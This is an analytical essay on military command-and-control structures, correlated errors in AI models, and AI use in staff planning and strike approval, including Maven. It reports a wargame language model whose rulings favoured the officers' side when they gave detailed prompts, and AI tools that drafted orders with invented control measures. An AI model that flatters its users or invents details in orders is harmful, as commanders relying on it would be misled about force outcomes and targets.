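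Delegation cut the number of steps between request and clearance from 12 to 6, 13 to 9 or 10 to 6, depending on the area. It also reduced dependence on a few busy headquarters. Analysts measure this dependence with betweenness centrality, which reflects how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. For a target in a coalition brigade's area, the score of the task force's fires cell fell from 18 to 0.5, so far fewer messages would need rerouting if the cell lost communications.

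Another measure, sociometric status, needs more care because it can be mistaken for workload. It divides the number of messages a node sends and receives by the number of other nodes. The coalition brigade's own fires cell handled 14 messages before delegation and 12 after, but its status rose from 2.33 to 3 because the network had fewer other nodes.

Au and Lo counted steps rather than minutes, and they describe the results as inconclusive. The air support centre would need airspace specialists, and it would lose direct contact with the operations centre, which has more complete information about the airspace. Software could share that information continuously, which might preserve most of the time saved. Without that information, the support centre could complete all six steps quickly and still clear a missile to cross the path of an aircraft it didn't know about.

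## What structural models explain and what they leave out

Structural models describe an organisation by its positions and the links between them in order to explain or predict its performance. The C2 approach space and the network graphs are both structural models. A large part of their appeal is that they need few resources. Au and Lo, for example, compared two ways of clearing airspace using a workshop and a list of messages instead of live missile launches.

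Structural models make rival arrangements easier to compare, because anyone who proposes a new headquarters has to specify what it would receive and from whom. They also expose bottlenecks. In the river crossing, every request to fire near the hospital goes through the division commander. If an analyst removes the commander from the graph, no route to approval remains, so the analyst can ask before the battle who decides if the commander is asleep or dead.

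Simulations let researchers change one condition while holding the others constant, which no army can do in a real war. Simpson (2015), in *Command and Control in the Information Age*, modelled an air operations centre, the headquarters that directs an air campaign, under a conventional structure and an edge structure, then raised the share of irrelevant information and gradually broke up the centre's computer systems. Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, compared four command approaches and varied where facts entered the organisation. In one version, each key fact reached the team that needed it, and in another, more than half arrived elsewhere. They found that looser rules on sharing information couldn't make up for a command approach that didn't suit the problem.

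### How many failures were structural?

Marius Vassiliou of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied 20 command and control failures since the First World War. Vassiliou (2016), in *Mission Success*, sorts them into two kinds. In some, people could not communicate because of security rules or broken or incompatible equipment. In others, they could have communicated but did not, because they lacked trust, will or knowledge. A badly chosen organisational structure can cause either kind or make it worse.

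*The Mission Value Pyramid* (Vassiliou and Alberts, 2018) recounts the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980, which had nearly all of these faults. A transport plane on its way to a landing site called Desert One met a dust cloud that endangered the eight helicopters behind it. The crew had orders to keep radio silence. They might have sent a warning by secure satellite radio, but couldn't work out its coding settings. One helicopter dropped out with a suspected blade failure, and two more landed, including the leader's. A command centre in Egypt told the leader to carry on, but the other pilot couldn't hear the call and flew back to the carrier with all the spare parts. That pilot later said he would have continued if he had known the landing site was clear. The commanders cancelled the mission, and during the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight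 people.

A graph of this force would have shown that no single officer commanded both the planes and the helicopters, and that the helicopters had no link to Desert One. It would probably also have shown the satellite radio as a working link.

The table sorts nine of the cases that Vassiliou and Alberts describe, separately or together, by the causes they give.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of cause |
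|---|---|---|
| Savo Island, 1942 | An Allied admiral left for a meeting without telling the deputy, who was now in command | Behaviour |
| Desert One, 1980 | No unified command, incompatible radios, radio silence | Organisation, equipment and rules |
| Grenada, 1983 | Marines and Army Rangers couldn't reach each other by radio | Equipment and its use |
| King's Cross fire, London, 1987 | Emergency services had incompatible systems and coordinated poorly | Organisation, equipment |
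| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Eleven countries' militaries and many aid agencies worked without coordination | Organisation |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Unclear roles, incompatible radios, and a general who cancelled an evacuation plan without telling the agency running it | All three |
| Russia–Georgia war, 2008 | Russian services' systems didn't work together, and a general reportedly ran air operations by mobile phone | Equipment |
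| Black Saturday fires, Australia, 2009 | Unclear senior roles and incompatible police radios | Organisation, equipment |
| Oslo attacks, 2011 | A suspect's description took two hours to reach the right people | Behaviour |

Organisation contributed to five of the nine failures and was the only cause of one. The count is rough because the categories overlap. The admiral at Savo Island made a personal mistake, but a rule that command passes only when the deputy acknowledges it would have caught the mistake. Such a rule is part of an organisation's structure. Vassiliou and Alberts conclude that these failures have as much to do with organisations as with communications technology, which seems about right. But a list of failures can't show how much structure matters, because it leaves out the operations that succeeded despite the same defects.

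### Charts and working arrangements

An organisation's formal structure consists of the positions, authority and links it has laid down, while its informal structure consists of the people its members actually consult, tell and obey. At Savo Island, the deputy, Captain Riefkohl, formally took command of the force when the admiral left, but in practice nobody was in command when the Japanese attacked. After Hurricane Katrina, police and National Guard troops worked side by side at the Louisiana Superdome, and each believed the other was supposed to lead.

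Modellers can build the network from observation. Event analysis for systemic teamwork (EAST) does this with three linked networks: a task network of what people did and in what order, a social network of who communicated with whom, and a knowledge network of the information they used. Walker, Stanton and colleagues applied EAST to a British battlegroup headquarters on exercise in *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties* (2009). They transcribed video and audio from the command post, interviewed key staff, and had experts help interpret the results.

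The planning staff were the most central people in the social network, with a score of 1.33, compared with 1.11 each for the commander and the chief of staff. The network and the information in use changed during planning, so a single fixed diagram would have misdescribed this headquarters for much of the day. The network's density, a measure of how interconnected its members are, was 0.03 while the commander was giving direction, 0.13 while officers worked on their own tasks and 0.20 while they reviewed plans together. Of 18 key items of information, such as terrain and the enemy's position, six were in use at one stage of planning and 13 at another.

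Walker and colleagues also noticed that planning often mattered as much as the plan, because officers came to understand the situation by working through it together. A planning tool that gave them a finished picture might save time but keep them from developing that understanding.

EAST captures the work that an organisation chart misses. But it records only what one group did in one exercise, so it can't predict what the same officers would do after a reorganisation. To find out, an army would have to reorganise a headquarters, at least for an exercise, and observe it again.

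### Links, understanding and belief

After the Oslo bombing, a citizen gave police a description of the likely bomber and the licence number of his vehicle. The officers had a way to pass this up the chain but didn't use it for at least 20 minutes. By the time the information reached the right people, the shootings on Utøya island had begun. A network model would record a working link with a long delay, but it would leave out the reason for the delay. The officers had no technical reason to wait. They hadn't recognised how important the information was, and a faster radio wouldn't have helped them do so.

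Dekker's misunderstanding factor lengthens the delay between units that understand each other badly. This can represent the time spent repeating a message, but not a recipient who understands the message and doesn't believe it.

The SAS-085 simulations had a similar weakness. Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013) concede in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* that their measures captured how often members interacted but not how well. Once they accounted for decision rights and information, more interaction was associated with slightly less agility, although the effect was not statistically significant. They suggest that organisations may interact more because part of the network is down. An analyst who only counts messages therefore can't tell whether a busy link is a sign of trouble.

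### One force, several approaches

Models often give a force a single position, such as "collaborative". Davis and Huber argue in *Heterogeneous C2*, an annex to SAS-085's report, that this is often wrong even as an ideal. Partners who trust each other, share objectives and have similar capabilities may do best with one approach. Where trust is minimal, they expect a mixture to be better, however similar the capabilities are. The mixture can vary between functions, phases, areas and groups of partners, and between the three dimensions. A special forces team might receive all available information and wide freedom of action, while a national government keeps the right to approve any strike on a mosque.

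An average cooperation score can hide large differences between the partners in a coalition. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that NATO members work together at 0.9, with a local army at 0.4 and with a militia at 0.3, while the army and the militia manage 0.1 with each other. The average is about 0.43, which describes none of the four relationships. Someone trying to raise it might press the army and the militia to share intelligence, although they have good reason not to. Davis and Huber recommend plotting each relationship separately and reporting a range. Their argument, which rests on logic and earlier case studies, explains why a skilful coalition may have a low overall score, but they do not specify what mix of relationships would work well in a particular operation.

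### Structure under attack

An enemy tries to break the command structure that an analyst's model describes. In a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942, Japanese shellfire killed the admiral and the captain aboard the cruiser USS San Francisco. The ship kept fighting because authority to make decisions passed to junior officers.

The SAS-085 simulations partly dealt with this by including damaged networks. But they kept decision rights fixed, and Bernier and colleagues acknowledge that those rights might no longer suit the information still available. Under fixed decision rights, a simulated San Francisco would have kept waiting for orders from dead commanders.

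The agility scores are also limited because the researchers chose the circumstances in advance. An approach that succeeds in 90 of 100 circumstances scores 0.9, but an enemy will try to bring about one of the other ten. A harder test would let a second team watch the force and then choose which links to cut.

### From small simulations to war

Vassiliou warns that engineers who know how a military radio network performs with ten nodes can't be sure how it will perform with 20, or whether a network that works in a desert will work in a city. Command methods may have the same problem. In 1870, the largest battles between Prussia and France involved about 100,000 men on each side, and the coordination that mission command still required was manageable. At the Marne in 1914, with about a million men on each side and primitive electronic communications, it was not. By 1940 the armies were larger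 still, but better communications had made coordination manageable again. Even a model that fitted the 1870 war perfectly would have led planners to choose mission command for 1914, when it failed. The wars differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the danger of applying a model to new conditions but doesn't prove that army size and communications caused the failure.

Bernier and colleagues reply that they combined six different experiments and treated them statistically as a sample from an unlimited population of possible experiments. But the designers didn't draw the sample at random. They worked from the same theory, and three of the six experiments used versions of the same puzzle. The experiments were also simulations, so even a perfect sample of them would support conclusions only about other simulations.

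Results from the field would help, but a later NATO group, SAS-104, reported that integrating C2 agility theory into real capabilities "has just begun". For now, the models are better at ruling out bad arrangements than at choosing the best one. If a structure lacks a link in the model, it will also lack that link in war, but a small difference between two agility scores may disappear when real officers are involved.

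### Ten headquarters, one model

A structural model also normally treats its nodes as separate sources of judgement. Suppose ten headquarters each check an incorrect report that a bridge can carry tanks. Each has a 10% chance of missing the error, and any that catches it will warn the rest. If the ten err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten simply repeat one AI model's answer, the chance is 10%, even though the organisation chart is the same.

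Real headquarters would fall somewhere in between, because their data differ and their officers sometimes overrule the software. For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each have a 10% error rate, the probability that both err on the same case is 1% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 3.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 10% when ρ is 1. For ten checkers, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine the probability that all of them err, so the middle rows below use two different assumptions.

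| How the errors are related | Chance that all ten miss the error |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00000001% |
| ρ = 0.3, some errors harder to spot than others (a beta distribution of difficulty) | About 0.2% |
| ρ = 0.3, all ten answer alike 30% of the time and independently otherwise | 3% |
| Fully correlated | 10% |

Even the lower of the two middle figures is about 20 million times the figure that assumes independence, so a modest correlation removes most of the protection that ten separate boxes on a chart seem to offer.

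Tests of AI models have found correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Majority voting does little to correct such errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among more accurate models.

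Human staffs aren't independent either, because they share doctrine, schools and intelligence reports. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any finding of too much agreement depends on the baseline. Ten human staffs are a fairer baseline than perfect independence. AI still looks worse by that comparison, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for military headquarters.

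Buying models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model would often help more than choosing one from a different family.

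Analysts can also check models for shared errors without knowing the correct answers. For example, an analyst can ask each model separately whether a bridge can carry tanks and whether it cannot. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses models whose answers are wrong but consistent, so passing it is only weak evidence that a model's answers are correct.

A shared model can still be the better choice when headquarters have separate tasks. If the model misses 1% of errors and ten independent staffs miss 10% each, an error misleads 0.1 headquarters on average with the model and one without it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which concerns fields such as hiring and lending, similarly cautions against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with single-crop farming. But if the headquarters are supposed to check each other, the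 ten staffs are much safer, because one correct headquarters can warn the rest.

Analysts could show how headquarters depend on an AI model by drawing the model as a separate node linked to every headquarters that uses it. They could then test its failure as they would test the loss of a radio relay, although a faulty model, unlike a failed relay, may keep sending answers that look normal. Sensors can also depend on a single model. A rule that requires four sensors to agree before an alarm adds little protection if one classifier interprets the data from all four.

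## AI in the headquarters staff

Network models usually represent a headquarters as a single node with a delay. In a real division headquarters, that delay comes from many officers reading reports, drafting plans and briefing each other. AI can now do part of this work, so some analysts argue that staffs should be much smaller.

### Why staffs grew and what that costs

Armies have usually dealt with complexity by dividing the work. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the growth of staffs through the continuous fronts of the First World War and the joint and coalition operations of the Second. Air, space and cyber operations later brought in more specialists. In an article for The Conversation (2025), Jensen calls the habit of adding people to solve ever more complex problems the "Napoleonic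 staff trap".

A larger staff needs more coordination. If all officers have to keep each other informed, 10 officers form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Dividing them into sections cuts the number of conversations, but information then passes through more people. Some sections can also get ahead of others. Jensen and Strohmeyer quote an observation that a division's main command post can outpace the supply and protection staff, who work in separate posts.

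A large headquarters is also easier to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) includes an image of the electronic emissions of a brigade training in California, with the command posts in bright red. In Ukraine, even very small signals have brought attacks by drones and other weapons within minutes (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). A smaller command post can pack up and move sooner. But ten officers who constantly exchange data with a distant server might emit more than fifty who work from local computers, so replacing people with software makes a headquarters harder to find only if the software uses the network sparingly.

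### The planning process, step by step

The US Army plans in seven steps. A staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action (candidate plans), wargames them and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the order.

Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division described for the Modern War Institute how their brigade used AI in this process at a training centre in Louisiana. When a mission arrived, they fed the division's order into a tool that listed tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour, officers had checked the list and sent subordinate battalions a warning order, which lets units start preparing.

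In mission analysis, staff officers work out what the order requires, what the enemy may do and what they themselves are assuming. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on this step at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students used the standard method, with minimal AI support, while two others built AI agents. One agent read all the documents and listed tasks, constraints and assumptions. Another covered terrain and the enemy, a third combined their work into a mission statement, and a fourth made the slides.

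The fourteen students took about five hours and the pair took two, including one hour setting up the agents. The pair's briefing reached 60% "equivalence" to the larger team's, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It also lacked a risk assessment because of gaps in the agents' instructions.

The fourteen-person team spent roughly 70 person-hours, and the two-person team with AI spent four. But the experiment changed team size and tools together, so it can't show whether fourteen people with AI would have done better than two. The article also doesn't explain who scored the briefings or how.

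The brigade in Louisiana kept AI in the background when it developed courses of action. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer stood at a map and worked out where to concentrate their forces, what the reserve would do and how much risk to accept. The brigade chose to give this role to people; technical limits did not require it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action itself.

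In wargaming, the staff plays out each course of action as a series of moves, enemy reactions and countermoves. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how officers at the same college used a language model as umpire. When they described every friendly action in detail, its rulings consistently favoured their side. A shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave results they considered more realistic.

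In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power and the enemy would fall to 40%. The officers thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model pointed to the aircraft and artillery supporting the battalion, which they had unconsciously assumed would have little effect. They reran the turn with weaker support:

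| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article treats these reruns as proof that the model's logic was sound. They show that its rulings moved in a sensible direction, but not that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength. The officers preferred the shorter prompt because its results felt realistic, but the same sense of what was realistic had led them to overlook the air support. The clearest benefit was that the model exposed an assumption the staff could then discuss.

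There is less evidence about AI in the next step, comparing courses of action. An agent in the mission-analysis experiment proposed criteria for this comparison, a task that can decide the result. Suppose a corps can cross a river at a ferry landing, which scores 9 for speed and 4 for safety, or upstream, which scores 5 and 9. If both criteria count equally, upstream wins by 7 to 6.5. If speed counts for 70%, the ferry landing wins by 7.5 to 6.2. The commander should therefore set the weights, preferably before seeing the scores.

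In the Louisiana brigade, only people gave approval. The officers did not let AI determine the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fire or sign orders.

The brigade staff's most original use of AI was in writing the order. The plans officer talked through the operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed it, and other officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's standard format. The brigade's executive officer also had AI generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

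The brigade took about 23 hours to produce each of three orders. Its officers say this is much faster than most brigades at a training centre, but no other brigade planned the same missions without AI for comparison. The officers also found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their advance), invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors before they could do any harm, but nobody knows how many others they missed. The time saved is useful only if the checking remains thorough.

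### Three designs for a smaller staff

The brigade added AI to an ordinary staff, but Jensen and Strohmeyer propose redesigning the staff around AI agents. They describe three ways to do it, each inspired by a sociologist's theory. Suppose a division has to defend a river line.

A Networked Staff keeps the usual sections but makes them smaller and gives each an AI agent. The intelligence section and its agent work out how the enemy might attack. Their results go straight to the artillery agent, which plans where to fire and checks the plan against ammunition stocks. Officers review what the agents produce. If an enemy breaks the links between agents, each section has to plan alone.

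A Relational Staff has the fewest people. Agents for intelligence, artillery, supply and other functions form clusters, and each cluster produces a complete plan. One cluster might plan to hold the river and wear the attackers down, while another might plan to strike them before they reach it. A human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses between the plans or sends them back with new instructions. The design depends heavily on the switcher's judgement, and the enemy gains a lot by killing, deceiving or overloading that person.

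An Adaptive Staff works in a cycle of planning, execution and assessment. A small group of officers works with a planning agent on the river defence. Operations agents then keep adjusting the plan as supplies run down or the enemy changes direction, and the officers steer the revisions. This staff needs more people than a Relational Staff but fewer than a Networked one. The danger is that the agents may keep revising the plan, waiting for one more update while the enemy crosses the river.

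To test the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots helped imagine the three staffs, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and assessed them against a Chinese blockade, a precision strike campaign and a landing. Officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each, but the scores came from the chatbots.

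| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The chatbots rated the Adaptive Staff highest overall, mainly because it could change plans quickly and offered the enemy no single set of valuable targets. They rated the Relational Staff highest for the landing, where the defence has to coordinate many kinds of forces. The Adaptive Staff's reported overall score of 4.39 seems to be an error, since its three scenario averages give 4.23, but it would still rank first with the lower score.

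These scores are very weak evidence of how the staffs would perform. Chatbots scored designs that chatbots had helped to develop, and a staff described as constantly adapting will tend to score well on adaptability. The differences were statistically significant across 90 scores for each design, but repeated answers from three chatbots show only that their preferences were fairly stable. The researchers also never scored an existing staff, so they had no measurements to support their statement that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than traditional ones.

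The work also has a possible conflict of interest. The Pentagon's AI office funded it, and Jensen and Strohmeyer's own page lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI. They do call the results "only illustrative", and their main recommendation, a long series of wargames between competing staff designs, would make sense whichever design the chatbots had preferred.

### Trials with people

Exercises with real officers are more informative, although Chapa and Cantu (2025) observe in *Human-Machine Planning* that enthusiasm for generative AI has so far outpaced results in industry and the military.

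Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team planning operations in the Pacific could use Donovan, which ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged its use at first because of problems in earlier games. Once the rules allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

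In the second exercise, student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They never considered Taiwan, and the AI didn't prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, can't come up with ideas that its data and instructions don't suggest. One exercise is too little to support such a general claim, especially since it used GPT-4o, which was much weaker than the models of late 2026. The AI also didn't cause the students' oversight, though it failed to correct it.

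Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they report no results for a comparable team without AI. The first exercise is still useful because it shows how a team behaved when its AI-generated plan was wrong. Everyone started their thinking from the flawed plan, and the team lost time even after discovering the flaw.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) concern the faster decisions of battle managers, who direct forces during a fight. The second experiment, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, compared the software with human-only teams. According to Henley (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as those teams. Neither figure measures the quality of the options. When a team would have produced three good options, having 90 helps only if one of them is better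 and someone can find it.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a third experiment, which brought in Canada and the United Kingdom. In the latest experiment, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew through baseline runs and runs with companies' software, while another program measured both. This is a good way to isolate the software's effect. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates, only the researchers' conclusion that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention.

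The Army's trials are much larger. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one network and shared data. The 4th Infantry Division tried it in five training events and then in a full division exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. In May 2026, the 25th Infantry Division used a shared data platform to connect sensors, artillery and airspace managers in Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service.

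The main test was a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports about 10,000 participants, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force. The organisers linked live troops with people in simulators and computer-generated units (U.S. Army, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*). Afterwards the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized". Officials called the exercise a success, though some of the hardware had problems in the heat.

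An opposing force makes a trial realistic but doesn't provide a comparison group. To measure how much NGC2 improves decisions, the Army would need a similar division using the old systems to fight the same opponent, and it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. The exercise therefore supports the claim that a division can operate with NGC2, but provides little evidence of how much better it operates or whether it could do so with fewer staff.

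The Army is expanding the system anyway. By September 2026, III Armored Corps was receiving the network equipment and computers, with the data and application layers to follow later. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to start receiving software for the complete system in October. Its commander wants the system throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027. Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that this depends on money Congress has yet to approve. The Army has requested $904 million for NGC2 for that year.

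### Data the software can't reach

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines two kinds of staff work that AI might speed up as much as the Maven system has sped up targeting. The tools it proposes for them don't yet exist, and the data layer may be the hardest part to supply.

The first case is supplying artillery units with ammunition. A staff forecasts how much the guns will need, finds out what each unit has left, prepares an order and plans the delivery. Maven already holds the planned targets, so it could help with the forecast. With data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could also keep a draft order up to date and suggest routes, much as delivery companies do.

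But the second step relies on unit reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If a battery has 40 shells left but its last report lists 200, better software will still send the trucks to the wrong place, and will do so sooner. The Army is developing a digital reporting tool to reduce such errors.

The second case is the joint air tasking cycle, which plans a day of air missions over the preceding 72 hours. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. It frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when strikes on newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. Aircraft on alert can respond sooner, but only to a few targets.

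| Hours before the missions | What the staff does | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turns commanders' guidance into objectives | Outside the study |
| 60 to 36 | Develops and ranks targets | Keep one current target list for every headquarters |
| 48 to 18 | Chooses weapons, then assigns aircraft and crews | Gather data on what is available and calculate a schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Writes the detailed order | Draft the order, with versions for allies |

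Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect experienced officers to keep choosing the weapons. Scheduling suits software better because it resembles delivering parcels from warehouses to customers. Writing the order is also promising, but using software to cut that stage from six hours to one would only shorten the whole cycle from 72 hours to 67. Larger time savings have to come from the earlier stages, where staffs spend much of their time collecting information and reconciling different versions of it.

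That information often sits in spreadsheets and slides. Security rules and poor communications can force headquarters to edit separate copies, which soon diverge. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's spreadsheet, aircraft could bomb that building. An AI tool with access to only one copy could make the same mistake. This is why CSET puts access to data ahead of software development and recommends tackling the bureaucratic obstacles first.

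The staff college experiments are limited in what they can show because their organisers gave the agents a complete set of scenario documents in machine-readable form. A real staff would first have to obtain the documents, and some of its members are there to telephone other units and ask what they have.

### How small can a staff be?

The case for smaller staffs is strongest for clerical work. If software keeps timelines, task lists and slides consistent, a headquarters needs fewer people for that work, and those who remain have fewer colleagues to coordinate with. The Louisiana brigade's experience supports this, although the brigade used the time it saved to think rather than to reduce its staff.

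One objection to giving staff work to AI is that the work trains future commanders. An officer who has spent years estimating how long a column takes to move will notice when a timetable is wrong by an hour. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that officers who routinely hand such work to machines may lose the judgement it builds. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* argues that AI can instead sharpen officers' skills by freeing them for creative and ethical questions. That is possible, but the section chiefs who caught the brigade's errors had presumably learned what a correct order looks like by writing many themselves. The problem is worst for the Relational Staff, which needs an exceptionally experienced commander but removes most of the jobs in which officers gain experience.

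AI can also provide training. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), language models play the superior headquarters in a staff college exercise. The exercise needs fewer people to run, so students could practise more often. They still do their own planning, so the practice might replace some of the experience officers would lose in smaller staffs. It probably can't replace all of it, since an exercise lasts only days, compared with years for a staff posting.

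A small staff also has fewer people to do the work by hand when its systems fail. The college's fourteen students spent about 70 person-hours on mission analysis. Two officers whose software stopped working would need about 35 hours to do the same work, even if they divided it perfectly, whereas the Louisiana brigade finished whole orders in 23 hours. The brigade's officers relied on commercial tools in a connected, unclassified setting, and they advise other staffs to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse without AI. Tools that run on local computers would help against jamming, but not against heat, power cuts or corrupted data.

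The third objection is that AI may narrow the options before the commander sees them. Even if it generates far more of them, a commander can't read 90 plans, so something has to choose which few to present. In a traditional staff, an officer who dislikes the favoured plan can say so at the briefing. A smaller staff has fewer officers to object, and the software may have discarded the alternative they would have defended. Jensen and Strohmeyer's competing clusters of agents could supply some disagreement, but less than it seems if they all run on one model and share its errors.

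Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they consult AI. The Louisiana brigade did this by building its plans at the map and using AI mainly before and after. The commander could also ask to see a few randomly chosen rejected options to check whether the software was discarding good ones. Both practices take time that officers may not have in an army that has already cut its staffs to the minimum.

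A headquarters would be safer introducing the software first and removing posts later. It could switch off its AI without warning during an exercise to see whether the remaining officers could still produce a usable order in time, even a shorter and simpler one. If they couldn't, the headquarters would have cut too many posts.

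## AI in the approval of attacks

The brigade in Louisiana let AI draft its orders, but only its officers could authorise fire. Armed forces separate approval from planning because a sound plan can still include a strike on the wrong building. Approval authority is a named person's right to authorise an attack on a target. A superior delegates it, usually with limits, and its holder need not command the unit that fires. A division commander might give it to the colonel who runs the headquarters at night, but only for targets outside towns.

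### From detection to assessment

American forces take a planned target through roughly the stages below. In this invented case, drone video shows trucks unloading crates at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A classifier or an analyst flags the trucks | Nobody has yet decided anything about an attack |
| Nomination | Analysts build a file with coordinates, images and the warehouse's military value, and propose it for the target list | The officer who submits the file |
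| Vetting | Other intelligence staff check that the file is accurate and current | Intelligence officers, who can send it back |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | A lawyer assesses whether the attack would be lawful, and specialists estimate civilian deaths for a given weapon and hour | The lawyer and specialists advise |
| Approval | A commander authorises the attack, refuses it or asks for more information | The holder of approval authority |
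| Strike | A crew releases the weapon | The crew, who can abort if they see something wrong |
| Assessment | Analysts compare images from before and after | The commander, who may order another strike |

If a missile launcher appears when aircraft are already in the air, the staff have to answer the same questions in minutes, and a few people may do several of these jobs.

Nominating a target means proposing it for the target list. Recommending means advising what to do about it, such as dropping two bombs at 3 a.m. Approving means permitting the attack. Software can nominate and recommend without the authority to approve, just as a junior analyst can.

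The commander who approves an attack depends heavily on the earlier stages. The commander probably hasn't watched the drone video and sees a file with a photograph, an estimate of civilian deaths and a lawyer's note. The estimate can also determine who approves the attack. For example, a brigade commander might be allowed to approve only attacks that are expected to kill no civilians, with all others going to the division. If a program then estimates zero deaths instead of two, the brigade commander can approve the attack without a more senior officer seeing the file.

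### One display from the operator to the President

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the main software that American forces use in this process. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to Congress, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that analysts used to watch video for sixteen hours a day and switch between eight disconnected screens. Maven brings such material into one display, along with intercepted signals and commercial data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

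Maven is now used at several stages of the process. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that it identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. According to Air Force Times, Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The drafting is the more worrying of these uses, because a lawyer is supposed to test the case for a strike, and one who starts from a finished argument in favour has to work harder to find what is missing.

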